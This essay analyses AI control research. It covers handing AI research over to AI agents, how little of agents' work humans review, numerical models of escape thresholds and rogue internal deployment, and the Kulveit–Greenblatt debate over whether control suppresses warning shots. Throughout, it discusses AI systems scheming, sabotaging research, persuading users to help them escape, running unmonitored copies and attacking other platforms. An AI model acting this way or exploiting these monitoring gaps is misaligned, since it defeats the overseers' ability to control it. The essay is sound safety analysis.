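Redwood Research expects such tests to help a lab improve its AIs but not to provide strong assurance. Redwood expects "a huge mess" if the lab has only a few months. Redwood is also very uncertain about how anyone would estimate the chance that a handover would go well.

The lab would therefore have to compare handing over to AIs with the alternatives. If a less careful rival were about to overtake it, a risky handover might be the best choice left. Redwood Research accepts that if time were short enough, it could make sense to hand over even to AIs that are probably scheming. So a careful lab's decision to hand over would not show that the period of control had succeeded.

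Companies also have reasons to manage the handover badly. Handing over sounds more frightening than training a stronger model, so a company might delay preparing for it while its models became more capable. An honest AI might tell staff that their company had been reckless, which would give the company a reason to train the honesty out of it. The company might also ignore an AI that advised it to slow down.

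### Handing over by degrees

AI companies are already giving their models more and more of the work without having met any such standard. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tracks how far companies have delegated AI research and development to their own agents, looking separately at who does the work, reviews it and makes the decisions. The paper calls this process "handoff" and considers it complete when AI agents develop their own successors without any human direction, review or approval.

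Claude already writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday.

AI systems also do nearly all of the reviewing. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of those. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people see at most about one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that people review between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000.

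If human reviewers read one in every million transcripts, chosen at random, they would have about a 0.05% chance of seeing any part of a harmful plan spread over 500 transcripts. In practice they read what the monitors flag, so their chances may be far better, but only if the monitors work. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers, and they want companies to plant flaws in agents' work and report how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers.

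People still make most of the important decisions, such as whether to release a model. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. An AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad request while people supervise and approve the result.

But human approval may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time, though some of them might have chosen it anyway. They recommend that companies list the decisions they will never delegate to AI, and test whether the people making those decisions reject bad proposals from AI.

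They report that companies expect to complete the process in 2027 or 2028, citing an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and OpenAI's account of its own research plans. The date is therefore closer to a forecast and an ambition than to a schedule. But companies do face pressure to keep going. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people, so removing all of that waiting would make the sessions five times as fast.

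A company could therefore carry out much of a handover just by removing delays, without deciding that its models were trustworthy. Pistillo and colleagues warn that if one of those models were misaligned, it could influence how the company trained and tested the next. Redwood's plan also includes a partial handover, but the lab is supposed to extend its trust as it gathers evidence.

### Leaving the plan for later

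Greenblatt argued to Habryka that people don't need to work out the whole end of the control period in advance. He said it is hard to compete with future AI researchers. People could already do some things to prepare for AI that is too capable to control, but in his view researchers with AI help will later be able to do all of those things and more, so the work can wait until then.

Habryka said this was perhaps the part of the control approach he feared most. He distrusted the idea of making ourselves smarter first to be in a better position later, because he would expect to make a lot of mistakes in that kind of reasoning. He wanted to put "huge warning flags" on any proposal to build very powerful AIs and then see what to do with them, and he thought OpenAI's superalignment plan was roughly that. The people with the earliest access to the new AIs would have strong incentives to resist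 a coordinated slowdown, and could use the AIs to resist it.

Greenblatt agreed that a lab should absolutely have a plan, and said that not having one would be embarrassing and would let people avoid the problem. He also agreed that people should start now on everything they want the AIs to do, if only to show that it can work. He thought it would be better to restrict AI scaling immediately, if that were feasible.

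Greenblatt's original argument applies more to some kinds of work than others. Future researchers will have far more labour, but this helps only where AI can do the work and people can trust the result. According to Redwood Research, testing AIs before a handover probably depends on a lot of human labour and good taste, and AI can't easily speed this up until it is nearly ready for the handover. This is a good reason to prepare those tests early. Yet Redwood Research admits that its essay does not give a clear picture of exactly what a handover needs.

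### How much risk lies beyond the exit

Even a lab that gets through the period of control safely may have avoided only a small part of the danger. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth simplifies the future into two stages, early transformative AI and then superintelligence. He considers 2% to 20% a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI schemes successfully. But he expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity by default, so most of the risk comes in the later stage. In his view, the early AI's main job is to solve the alignment problems of superintelligence, and the main danger is that it fails to do so, perhaps by producing slop.

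A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* added numbers to this model. Humanity has to survive both stages, so:

chance of survival = (1 − early risk) × (1 − later risk)

With an early risk of 10% and a later risk of 99%, the chance of survival is 0.9%. The commenter assumed that a billion dollars spent on control would halve the early risk to 5%, which raises survival to 0.95%. The same money spent on alignment would cut the later risk to 98%, which raises survival to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both were well worth the money and that the model was not an argument against control. But in this example, spending on alignment increases the chance of survival by 18 times as much, which supports Wentworth if the two have to compete for funds.

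The difference is large because the later risk is set at 99%. The commenter assumed that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving whichever stage it is spent on. The table applies the same rule to lower values of the later risk, keeping the early risk at 10%.

| Later risk | Survival with no extra spending | Survival if control halves the early risk | Survival if alignment work lowers the later risk |
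|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% (later risk 98%) |
| 90% | 9% | 9.5% | 16% (later risk 82%) |
| 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 60% (later risk 33%) |
| 20% | 72% | 76% | 80% (later risk 11%) |
| 10% | 81% | 85.5% | 85.5% (later risk 5%) |

If the later risk is 50%, for example, alignment work cuts it to 33% and gains 15 percentage points, while control gains 2.5. Alignment still does better, but by a factor of six instead of 18, and at a later risk of 10% the two gains are equal. Control gains 50 times as much at 50% as at 99%, because surviving the early stage is worth more when there is a good chance of surviving what follows.

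Few people who work on control would accept the 99%. Greenblatt estimated the total risk of AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D, the plan closest to today's world. If the early stage carried a 10% risk of takeover, the risk in the later stage, given no takeover in the early one, would be about 39%.

The model has a deeper problem, because it treats the two stages as independent. The whole point of the proposal is that a lab which survives the early stage can use its AIs to make the later one safer. The following version adds that link, and its numbers are only an illustration. Let *h* be the chance that a lab which survives the early stage reaches a good handover. Suppose the later risk is 10% after a good handover, in line with Redwood's guess, and 99% otherwise. Then:

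chance of survival = (1 − early risk) × (0.90*h* + 0.01(1 − *h*))

Survival is 0.9% if *h* is zero, as before, and about 17% if *h* is 20%. Each further ten percentage points of *h* adds about eight points to survival, but halving the early risk without changing *h* adds only about one point. Control therefore improves survival far more if it improves the research than if it only prevents an early catastrophe.

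Control improves the research more when the main threat to it is sabotage rather than honest error. Suppose that either can prevent a good handover, and that *h* is the chance of avoiding both. In the next table, control halves both the early risk and the chance of sabotage, while work on checking research halves the chance of honest error.

| Main obstacle | Survival with neither | Survival with control | Survival with better checking |
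|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error (75%, with sabotage at 20%) | 17% | 20% | 41% |
| Sabotage (75%, with honest error at 20%) | 17% | 43% | 19% |

Wentworth's argument still holds after the correction if honest error is the main obstacle, but Shlegeris's view is stronger if the main obstacle is sabotage. The added link makes control look much better than it did in the comment, but it doesn't show which row is closer to the truth.

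Wentworth also considers a longer chain, with several generations of AI between the first transformative one and superintelligence. Each generation has to be safe and has to get the next one to solve the alignment problems of the one after that. If each of ten generations had a 10% chance of failing, the whole chain would succeed about 35% of the time. If every generation halved the chance that the next would fail, as might happen in a Basin of Good Deference, the chain would succeed about 81% of the time. If the chance of failure doubled each time, only about 9% of chains would get past the fourth generation. A lab would have to hand over before it could observe which pattern its AIs followed.

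## What control changes about the first escape

Whether people get through the early stage depends partly on which AI escapes first, and some critics say that control changes only that. If labs keep building stronger models, one will eventually beat its safeguards, and better safeguards only mean that the first AI to escape will be more capable. This could be good or bad, depending on how capable an escaped AI would have to be before the rest of the world couldn't defeat it.

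An example with invented numbers shows why. Let A be the capability at which a model first escapes from a lab that doesn't practise control, and B the higher capability at which one first escapes from a lab that does. Let R be the highest capability at which people could still shut down an escaped AI before it did irreversible global damage. Suppose A is 100 points, B is 130, and the lab's best model gains five points a month. Control then delays the first escape by six months.

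| R | First escape without control | First escape with control | First catastrophic escape if nobody reacts to earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Month 0, catastrophic | Month 6, catastrophic | Month 0 without control, month 6 with it |
| 115 | Month 0, survivable | Month 6, catastrophic | Month 3 without control, month 6 with it |
| 150 | Month 0, survivable | Month 6, survivable | Month 10 either way |

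If R is 90, any model that can escape is already too strong for the world to defeat. Control then postpones the catastrophe by six months, or prevents it if the lab finishes its alignment research in that time or stops building stronger models before they reach 130 points.

The critics' objection is strongest if R is 115. Without control, a 100-point model escapes and people defeat it. Control delays the first escape until a 130-point model gets out, and people can't defeat that model. The first escape is then catastrophic instead of survivable, unless the lab has used the six months well.

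Even then, control does harm only if the survivable escape would have made people act. If everyone carries on as before, the uncontrolled lab's models pass 115 points in month 3, and the next escape is catastrophic. The controlled lab reaches that point three months later.

If R is 150, control only postpones a survivable escape. A catastrophic escape still comes in month 10, when models can beat both the safeguards and the world's defences. The delay may be worthwhile, because even a survivable escape could kill many people before anyone stopped the AI.

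To take over from outside the lab, an AI has to get past the safeguards and then defeat everyone else. It can do both only above the larger of two numbers, A and R without control, or B and R with it. The control window is therefore 30 points wide if R is 90, 15 if R is 115, and zero if R is 150. (The earlier figures of 200 and 225 points were for takeover.)

R could also change during the six months. If it starts at 115, it has to rise by 2.5 points a month, half as fast as the models improve, for the world to be able to defeat the 130-point model when it escapes. In general, the first escape under control is survivable if:

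r/g ≥ (B − R)/(B − A)

Here r is the monthly rise in R, g is the monthly rise in the models' capability, and R₀ is the value of R in month 0. If R started at 125, it would need to rise only a sixth as fast as the models' capability. The lab's contained models could help raise R by finding and fixing weaknesses in the world's computer systems. But R could fall if, for example, companies connected more factories, robots and weapons to networks that an AI could seize.

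### Raising the threshold on purpose

One supporter of control saw the same shift as a reason to value it. A critic had said that anyone who keeps fighting an ever more powerful enemy will eventually lose. The supporter replied, in a comment on Redwood Research's 2024 essay, that it is counterproductive for each person to try to solve the whole problem, and that people should instead try to raise the level of general intelligence at which bad things happen. The supporter called this "g(doom)", after "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

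The supporter thinks p(doom) is hard to work on directly, because one person's effect on it depends on how everyone else responds. It is easier to see how to raise g(doom). Making a lab's servers 10% more secure might mean an AI has to be 1% more intelligent to escape, and better alignment methods might mean a model becomes misaligned slightly later in training. Many such gains together would give governments more time to act and AI more time to do alignment research.

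At that rate, raising the escape threshold from 100 points to 130 would take about 26 successive improvements of 10%, which would make the servers about 12 times as secure. The supporter meant the 1% only as an example, but if the true figure is near it, a lab would need very large gains in security to contain a moderately more capable model.

Raising the escape threshold also does not always raise the level at which disaster happens. If B is 130 and R is 150, raising B to 140 leaves that level at 150, and the same effort would do more good strengthening the world's defences. If R is 115, raising B postpones disaster, but the lab gives up the survivable escape. The supporter and the critics could therefore agree on all the numbers and still disagree about control, because they have different expectations of how people would respond to an AI that escapes and loses.

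Failed attempts can raise B too. In Rob Wiblin's 2025 interview *Buck Shlegeris on controlling AI that wants to take over*, Shlegeris imagined a lab that catches its model trying to escape on a Tuesday and keeps using it. He thought it seriously plausible that the staff would feel safer on Wednesday than they had on Monday, because they would have learned how close the model came and could use the attempt to train better detectors. Wiblin asked whether one example would help if a model had many very different ways to escape, and Shlegeris said this was unclear.

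### The least careful lab

A lab can raise only its own threshold, and the first escape may happen at another lab. Suppose five labs each have a 1% chance of an escape every month. The chance of at least one escape in a year is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. If one lab cuts its monthly chance to 0.1%, the yearly chance across all five falls only to about 39%.

| Labs that cut their monthly chance from 1% to 0.1% | Chance of at least one escape in a year |
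|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| One | 39% |
| Two | 32% |
| Three | 24% |
| Four | 16% |
| Five | 6% |

Each further lab that improves its safeguards lowers the total chance of an escape by more than the one before, from about six percentage points for the first lab to almost ten for the fifth. A safeguard that every lab can adopt may therefore be worth more than a better one that only the most careful lab will use. If four labs had a monthly chance of 0.1% and the fifth had 5%, the total would be about 48%, higher than if none of the five had improved its safeguards.

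These figures assume that escapes are independent across labs and months, but they probably aren't. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that probably either all of a company's AIs are scheming against it or none are.

Suppose that each lab has a 10% chance of having scheming models, and that scheming models have a 10% chance of escaping each month. Each lab's chance of an escape in the first month is still 1%. But a lab whose models aren't scheming has no escapes all year, so the chance of at least one escape among the five labs falls from 45% to about 31%.

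Labs also train their models in similar ways, so scheming might appear at all of them or none. If there were a 10% chance that all five labs had scheming models, and otherwise none did, the chance of at least one escape in a year would be about 10%. One lab's efforts would make almost no difference to that chance, because if the models were scheming, at least one of the other four labs would almost certainly have an escape. Correlation therefore lowers the chance that anything escapes but makes it more likely that several AIs escape in the same year.

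The least careful lab may also have a weaker model than the leader. Suppose the leader practises control and a follower, whose models are four months behind, doesn't. In the example, the follower's first escape happens in month 4, when its model reaches 100 points, and the leader's happens in month 6. If R is 115, a survivable escape happens despite the leader's safeguards. The leader's control can prevent all survivable escapes only if its rivals are also careful, or are so far behind that the leader's model escapes first.

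If the follower published its models' weights, the models wouldn't need to escape, because anyone could run a 115-point model from month 7. The world would be unable to defeat anything stronger that turned out to be scheming. At best, the leader could then gain one more month by improving its safeguards beyond 130 points.

One defender of control accepts that control is unlikely to be enough if transformatively powerful models are open-weight. This defender guessed there was about an 80% chance that humans would lose control or more than a billion people would die if such a model was scheming and alignment methods had not improved. The guess was about 20% if everyone had an easy and reliable way to avoid serious misalignment. On this view, R is probably below the level at which AI becomes transformatively useful, so the world could not count on defeating the first such AI to escape.

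### Escaping or staying inside

An AI that wants to get away from its overseers may do better by staying inside the AI company than by escaping. Shlegeris told Wiblin that an escaped model would start with no money and no important secrets, and would have to rent or steal chips, perhaps enough to run ten copies of itself. Inside the company, it might gain the use of enough chips to run 100,000 copies, each about 15 times as fast as a person. At that speed, the copies inside could do as much thinking as 1.5 million people, compared with 150 people for the ten copies outside.

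A model running secretly inside the company could also put hidden flaws in military technology the company was building. Shlegeris worries more about rogue internal deployment than about escape, though he considers both very serious.

Starting a rogue deployment may be much easier than causing a catastrophe, according to Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024). Unless an AI is wildly superhuman, it would need to take many actions to gain enough power to threaten the world, and safeguards could catch it at each step. But a model that already has access to its own weights might need only about twenty lines of code to start running unmonitored. Even ten chips for an hour might let it take thousands of actions while it looked for a way to keep running longer.

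The two dangers also call for different defences. A lab can make weights harder to copy out of a data centre by limiting how much data may leave, but this doesn't stop a model from running on the chips inside. Suppose control raises the threshold for escape to 130 points but the threshold for rogue internal deployment only to 110. The first AI to get free of its overseers would then do so in month 2, through a rogue internal deployment rather than an escape.

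R would also be different for an AI inside the company. The company knows where its data centre is and can shut all of it down, or destroy it if necessary, though at great expense. Redwood Research therefore thinks rogue internal deployments may be harder to prevent than escapes but easier to end reliably. But the company can't act until it knows something is wrong, and until then the AI may have far more computing power than it could find outside.

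In a later comment on the 2024 essay, Buck Shlegeris still thought that rogue internal deployment was probably more important than escape for reducing the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, which METR (2025) reviewed, listed escape and persistent rogue internal deployment separately among nine ways its models might cause harm. Others on the list, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of future models, require neither, so a lab could raise both thresholds and still be in danger.

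A thief or a disloyal employee might also steal a model that could never have escaped by itself, in which case the model's own capability hardly matters. Redwood Research suggests that defences against rogue employees and outside hackers might also be mostly enough to contain scheming models of about human level. If so, a lab that doesn't take scheming seriously could still get much of the benefit of control by protecting its models from people.

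### How far a rogue AI could get in 2026

The best evidence about rogue internal deployment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers the agents that four leading companies were using internally in February and March 2026. METR assessed what harmful actions the agents could take (means), whether they might try (motive), and whether they could succeed despite the safeguards (opportunity). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

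In the example's terms, models may already have passed the threshold for starting a rogue internal deployment but were still well below R. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Its conclusion also depends on somebody investigating, and a small deployment might not prompt an investigation. The companies could redact information and withdraw without explanation, though METR says it stands by its conclusions.

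Nobody has comparable evidence about AI outside the lab. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control. It rated the evidence that AI can copy itself and keep running without human help (autonomous replication) as "speculative". Only two of the studies examined this ability, and their results conflicted.

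The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. It is also out of date, because Uuk and colleagues considered only models available up to mid-2025. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether the models of late 2026 could survive by themselves.

One participant in a discussion of rogue AI argued that an escaped AI of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely, even if the whole world tried, but did not think that survival alone would let it take over or do great damage. Such an AI would need a steady supply of chips, which governments and companies could guard more carefully once they knew what was happening.

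Shutting down an escaped AI completely is hard because people have to find every copy. If ten copies are running in different places and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one, they have about a 60% chance of finding them all. With 100 copies, the chance is below 1%, and any copy they miss can start again. If the AI is still confined to a data centre, the company can turn off every copy at once.

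An AI agent may not need to copy its own weights to escape. Another writer, who followed the autonomous agents that people were running on their own computers in 2026, pointed out that an agent might switch between companies that sell access to models, or fall back on an open-weight model. No single company could then shut it down by cutting off access. The writer had expected such agents to spiral out of control within weeks or months, but later decided that they weren't yet autonomous enough and put the chance of serious harm from them in 2026 below 20%.

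Once an AI escapes, time may matter as much as capability. Nobody reviews an escaped AI's actions, so it can do things that any overseer would have stopped, such as stealing money or recruiting followers, and can build up resources over months. An AI that people could have defeated in its first week might be too strong for them to defeat after a year. But by then the lab's newest models would be at 160 points. If the escaped AI were still at 100, people could use the new models against it, provided those models were trustworthy or the lab could still control them.

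Experiments are unlikely to settle how capable an escaped AI can be before the world can no longer defeat it. Researchers can test whether a model can rent a server, earn money or copy files in a simulated network, but Uuk and colleagues suggest that, for the most dangerous abilities, it may be impossible to responsibly gather strong evidence of how AI would behave in the real world.

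## The objection that control removes early warnings

An AI that escapes and loses might do more for safety than one that never gets out, because it would frighten people while they could still act. Kulveit turned this thought into an objection to control in March 2025. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, which he calls mostly a guess about how things will play out, he sees little role for control if alignment is going reasonably well. He is worried about worlds where alignment is failing, and there his argument runs as follows:

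1. Society already resists takeover by any single agent. Overthrowing the Chinese government, for example, is not easy.
2. Most of the misaligned AIs that control would stop would therefore have failed anyway, after causing trouble that everyone could see.
3. Visible trouble of moderate size makes people act, for instance by putting more pressure on the leading labs to behave responsibly.
4. When a lab stops an attempt inside its own systems, outsiders see nothing. The lab has strong reasons to play the incident down, since the full story could destroy the company. Kulveit expects vague statements along the lines of "our safety systems performed as designed, preventing bad things".
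5. Nobody changes course, the labs build more capable AI, and one day an AI beats both the safeguards and the world's defences.

Control would then make moderate warnings less likely, and ineffective warnings and full takeovers more likely.

In this argument, safeguards do harm by letting labs carry on undisturbed, not by making any particular AI more dangerous. Kulveit also thinks control takes some resources away from alignment, but doesn't consider this the main problem. His objection doesn't cover containment based on formal methods or theory, which he thinks has a better chance of holding stronger AI.

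The first two steps apply only to an AI strong enough to escape but too weak to defeat everyone else. The dispute is therefore about how much people learn when a lab stops such an AI, compared with how much they would learn if it escaped.

### Catching an AI as a success

Control researchers also want people to get evidence of misalignment, and they expect it to come from inside the lab. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* says a lab has caught its model when it sees the model take an action that is strong, direct evidence of scheming. Nobody should be able to explain the action as an accident after a thorough investigation.

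Redwood Research counts catching a misaligned AI as a success mainly because the lab becomes far more likely to shut its models down until somebody has a credible solution. The lab could also study the attempt, and later check whether differently trained models would go along with it. Outsiders can understand a caught AI more easily than most technical evidence, so catching one might also make international cooperation or strong domestic policy more likely.

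Learning from catches matters a lot if a model keeps trying. Redwood Research gives the example of safeguards that catch 99% of escape attempts. If the lab learns nothing from them, an AI that makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of escaping. If each catch halves the AI's chance of success on the next attempt, its total chance of escaping is about 2%.

However, a lab can stop an AI's misbehavior without detecting it. A safeguard may block an action without anyone investigating why the model took it. An attempt may also fail because a second copy of the model doesn't continue what the first one began. Kulveit's objection is strongest in these cases, because the lab is safe for the moment but even it gets no warning.

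### Whether a catch would make a lab stop

Redwood Research acknowledges that its case depends on labs responding sensibly. It wants them to commit in advance to stop using any model they catch trying to escape. That commitment could be hard to keep, because many people with a stake in the lab would oppose a shutdown. Business customers might also have contracts that penalise the lab whenever the model is unavailable, so Redwood suggests writing an exception for this case into those contracts.

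Shlegeris doubts that catching a misaligned AI in the act would change many minds. He told 80,000 Hours that he might already put the chance of misalignment at 30%, so even certainty would only roughly triple his estimate. People who had thought misalignment very unlikely would probably stay fairly sceptical and say that AIs do weird things sometimes. A rival that wanted to race ahead could claim that the company, or one alarmed employee, had rigged the model's training to produce the behaviour. Rigging would be easy, and nobody could prove that it hadn't happened.

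Such doubts limit how far the attempt should change someone's mind. Suppose everyone agrees that scheming is ten times as likely to produce the attempt as a fluke or a fake is. By Bayes' rule, someone who initially saw a 30% chance that the model was scheming should raise that to about 81%, but someone who started at one in 1,000 should move only to about 1%. The sceptic has taken the evidence fully into account and still sees little reason to stop. To bring the sceptic to even odds, the attempt would have to be about 1,000 times as likely under scheming.

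AI companies have already explained away weaker evidence of misalignment. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online companion to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that when companies saw AIs planning to steal their own weights, they dismissed each case because either the AI was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived. Catching an AI misbehaving during ordinary work would rule out the excuse that the test was contrived, but it would strengthen the excuse that the AI was incompetent, since the AI would have failed.

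In Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, Shlegeris accepts that companies may keep using models despite strong evidence that the models are trying to escape. Some might even be right to do so, if they needed the model to reduce a greater danger from other AIs. He guesses that a lab that kept roughly the same safeguards and learned from every escape attempt it caught would take on one to five times the risk it had run before the first catch. After ten to 1,000 catches, it would probably have enough examples to deal with most of the risk from escape attempts.

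These guesses make control look more useful, but they also suggest that catching an attempt is less useful as a warning, because a lab has less reason to stop when it can learn more from the attempt.

### Loud failures and quiet ones

Greenblatt answered Kulveit in the comments on *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*. He considered the concern a live one but doubted that it made control harmful overall. It would be surprising, he thought, if the best way to get evidence of misalignment were to avoid looking for it. He asked Kulveit for events that met three conditions:

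- Control measures would prevent the event, or control research would help to.
- The event would do a lot to make society respond to the risk of misalignment.
- The event would carry so little existential risk of its own that the warning was worth it.

The clearest example Greenblatt could think of was a fairly weak AI that escapes and gains some influence but is very unlikely to gain much more, with perhaps less than 1% expected loss of human control. The AI's best strategy for gaining power would also have to cause obvious damage, so that people react much more strongly than they would to news of a failed attempt. He found this combination unlikely, because an AI that can plan an escape can usually see that causing a scandal would be bad for it.

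He expects an AI that wants power to act quietly. It might start a rogue internal deployment, sabotage research or later training, or manipulate the people around it. It might also escape and do nothing dramatic until it had a good chance of winning. He thinks escape is the only one of these that could provoke a much stronger reaction if people discovered it late than if they caught the attempt. With a rogue deployment, for example, a company learns about as much from catching a model trying to start an unmonitored copy as from finding one already running.

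Outsiders also can't see what happens entirely inside a company, so Greenblatt thinks nobody will catch a rogue deployment or sabotage if the company doesn't. He thinks even an escape has a moderate chance of going unnoticed if the company misses it. Without control, there might therefore be no warning at all, and some of the measures he favours are meant to detect harm after it has happened.

Kulveit replied that seeking power invisibly is much harder than seeking it visibly, and that even quite smart AIs may make mistakes when they try to hide it. Without control, he expected that it would at least be clear afterwards what had happened. With control, he expected the power-seeking to be sneakier and to come from more intelligent AIs. He suggested that an AI might convince a powerful user that it was especially useful to them and at risk of deletion, and so persuade them to help it escape.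 Greenblatt thought this would probably draw little reaction, and that AIs whose weights were already public would have given the same warning earlier.

In these examples, Kulveit and Greenblatt disagree about how large incidents are likely to be. Kulveit expects a fairly smooth range from small accidents to large ones, and thinks control would prevent the small and medium ones. Greenblatt doesn't expect AIs to escape and kill many people until they have a plausible chance of taking over, so he expects few medium-sized incidents for control to prevent. Kulveit distrusts reasoning from a list of ways things could go wrong.

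Both could be right about different AIs. A patient schemer would behave as Greenblatt expects, but a model that breaks its restrictions to finish a task has no reason to hide it afterwards. If coherent scheming appears only in very superhuman AI, as Greenblatt had come to think likely by 2026, then most failures near the human level would be careless, and more incidents would be visible than he allowed for in 2025. But these incidents would be weaker evidence about scheming, because people could see that the AI had done damage and still conclude that it was only badly made.

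Visible failures may also become rarer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the people who investigated the attack calls it a major warning that "might be the last one we get".

### Who has to see the evidence

Greenblatt had written that "we" would get evidence of misalignment, and Kulveit asked who "we" were. He said that evidence reaching the public is very different from evidence reaching the safety team at an AI company. Greenblatt agreed that he had meant the company.

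Kulveit's first example was Sydney, the name Microsoft's Bing chatbot used for itself when it began to behave strangely in early 2023. Sydney frightened some people outside the labs, and others started a half-serious campaign to free it, an early demonstration of how an AI might get human help. Kulveit thinks properly implemented control would have prevented all of this. Greenblatt replied that almost any measure that affected the chatbot's behaviour would have prevented it. He also doubted that Sydney had done much to make society respond. Kulveit meant the example to show only that strange things can happen in public, and it is weak evidence for his third step.

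His second example, aviation, is better. People in the field often knew about a problem, but governments acted only after people died. Accidents also led governments to regulate safety, whereas previously some companies had fixed a fault and others had not. This applies directly to AI, because a lab that catches its own model will improve only its own safeguards. However, one plane crash doesn't make the next harder to survive, whereas an escaped AI might make later incidents harder to survive by copying itself and gathering resources. Airlines also learn a lot from near misses, and catching a misbehaving AI is the equivalent of a near miss.

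Kulveit asked whether any lab would shut down after catching its new model starting a rogue deployment or sabotaging the company's work. He expects no strong action by default. Shlegeris's later doubts partly support this view, but they don't show that the public would respond better.

A rival can accuse a lab of rigging an internal incident because the lab holds all the records. If an escaped AI harmed someone outside the lab, the victim would have separate records. The rival could still call the lab careless, but it would be harder to claim that nothing had really happened.

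Kulveit also expects AIs to gain a lot of influence inside labs by default, for example through long, meaningful conversations with staff about alignment, until the labs are partly serving their AIs. The main line of defence may then be between the labs and everyone else, rather than between the labs and their AIs. If a lab in that position caught an AI misbehaving, the evidence would go to the people least able to judge it. Greenblatt is less worried and thinks researchers can study whether AIs are leading staff astray, but Kulveit doubts that anyone could evaluate this easily.

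The public may not respond to moderate incidents either. Another commenter expected society to do almost nothing about strange AI behaviour until large numbers of people started losing their jobs, and thought that by then either AI would be aligned well enough or takeover would already be inevitable. If so, control loses nothing of value by preventing earlier incidents, because the warnings would have had no effect. The If Anyone Builds It article *Will there be warning shots?* likewise argues that society isn't prepared to take full advantage of such warnings.

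Some evidence supports Kulveit. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that within two weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, members of the House had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. But the bill is not yet law, and 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* judges that the attack still hasn't had the attention it deserves. Lawmakers who see only a hacking incident may also regulate hacking without addressing the danger of losing control of AI.

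### When a warning would be worth its risk

A simple rule shows what Kulveit's argument needs. It is only an illustration. Allowing an escape that control could have stopped reduces the total risk of catastrophe only if:

(p₁ − p₀) × D > E

Here p₁ is the chance that people respond seriously if the AI escapes, and p₀ is the chance that they respond seriously if the lab catches it first. D is how much a serious response would lower the risk of catastrophe, and E is how much the escape itself would raise that risk. If p₁ is 50%, p₀ is 20% and D is 20 percentage points, an escape would leave the risk lower than a catch would only if E is below 0.3 × 20, or 6 percentage points.

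| Chance of a response after an escape | Chance of a response after a catch | Risk that a response removes | Most risk the escape may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20 points | 6 points |
| 50% | 20% | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| 25% | 20% | 20 points | 1 point |
| 50% | 40% | 20 points | 2 points |
| 50% | 50% | 20 points | 0 |

The third row assumes that half of all escapes go unnoticed, so the chance of a response falls from 50% to 25%. That alone removes most of the case for allowing an escape. The value of D matters just as much. On Greenblatt's tentative figures, a warning that moved the world from his Plan D to his Plan A would remove about 26 points of risk, and the limit would rise to nearly 8 points. A warning that led only to somewhat better security would remove far less risk.

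Greenblatt's clearest example passes easily with the numbers in the first row, because the escape adds less than 1 point of risk and the limit is 6. He objects that such escapes are rare, and a lab that relaxed its safeguards couldn't choose which AIs escaped.

Suppose that some attempts would be loud escapes by weak AIs. Allowing one adds 1 point of risk but removes 6 by making a response more likely, for a net reduction of 5. The other attempts would be quiet ones by stronger AIs, each adding 5 points of risk. Nobody would notice these if they went ahead, so allowing one also gives up the 20% chance of a response that catching it would have brought. Losing that chance adds another 4 points, for a total of 9. Relaxing the safeguards therefore reduces overall risk only if more than about 64% of attempts are loud.

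The result changes if the safeguards block attempts without anyone noticing. The lab then gets no warning from either kind of attempt, and relaxing the safeguards becomes the better choice once about 36% of attempts are loud. A lab that wants to answer Kulveit's objection should therefore try to notice attempts as well as stop them.

Nobody can measure any of these quantities well. E may be the least reliable, because it depends on how strong an AI the world could defeat. If estimates of E were as far off as Redwood Research thinks control tests may be, an escape that seemed to add 1 point would probably exceed the limit of 6.

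The rule also counts only the risk of a final catastrophe, not the people a moderate one would kill. One commenter on *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* called it "naïvely evil" to let the world walk knowingly into a medium-sized catastrophe. Kulveit replied that he wasn't suggesting anyone deliberately create warnings. The commenter understood this, but said Kulveit was still suggesting that people not prevent them.

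Kulveit defended his position by comparing control to a small dam. The dam holds back the floods that come every one to ten years but not the fifty-year flood, and it may even burst and make the fifty-year flood worse. Because the river seems safe, people build houses beside it, and the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. The commenter objected to planning around other people's expected mistakes, which in this analogy means refusing to protect existing houses because more people might build.

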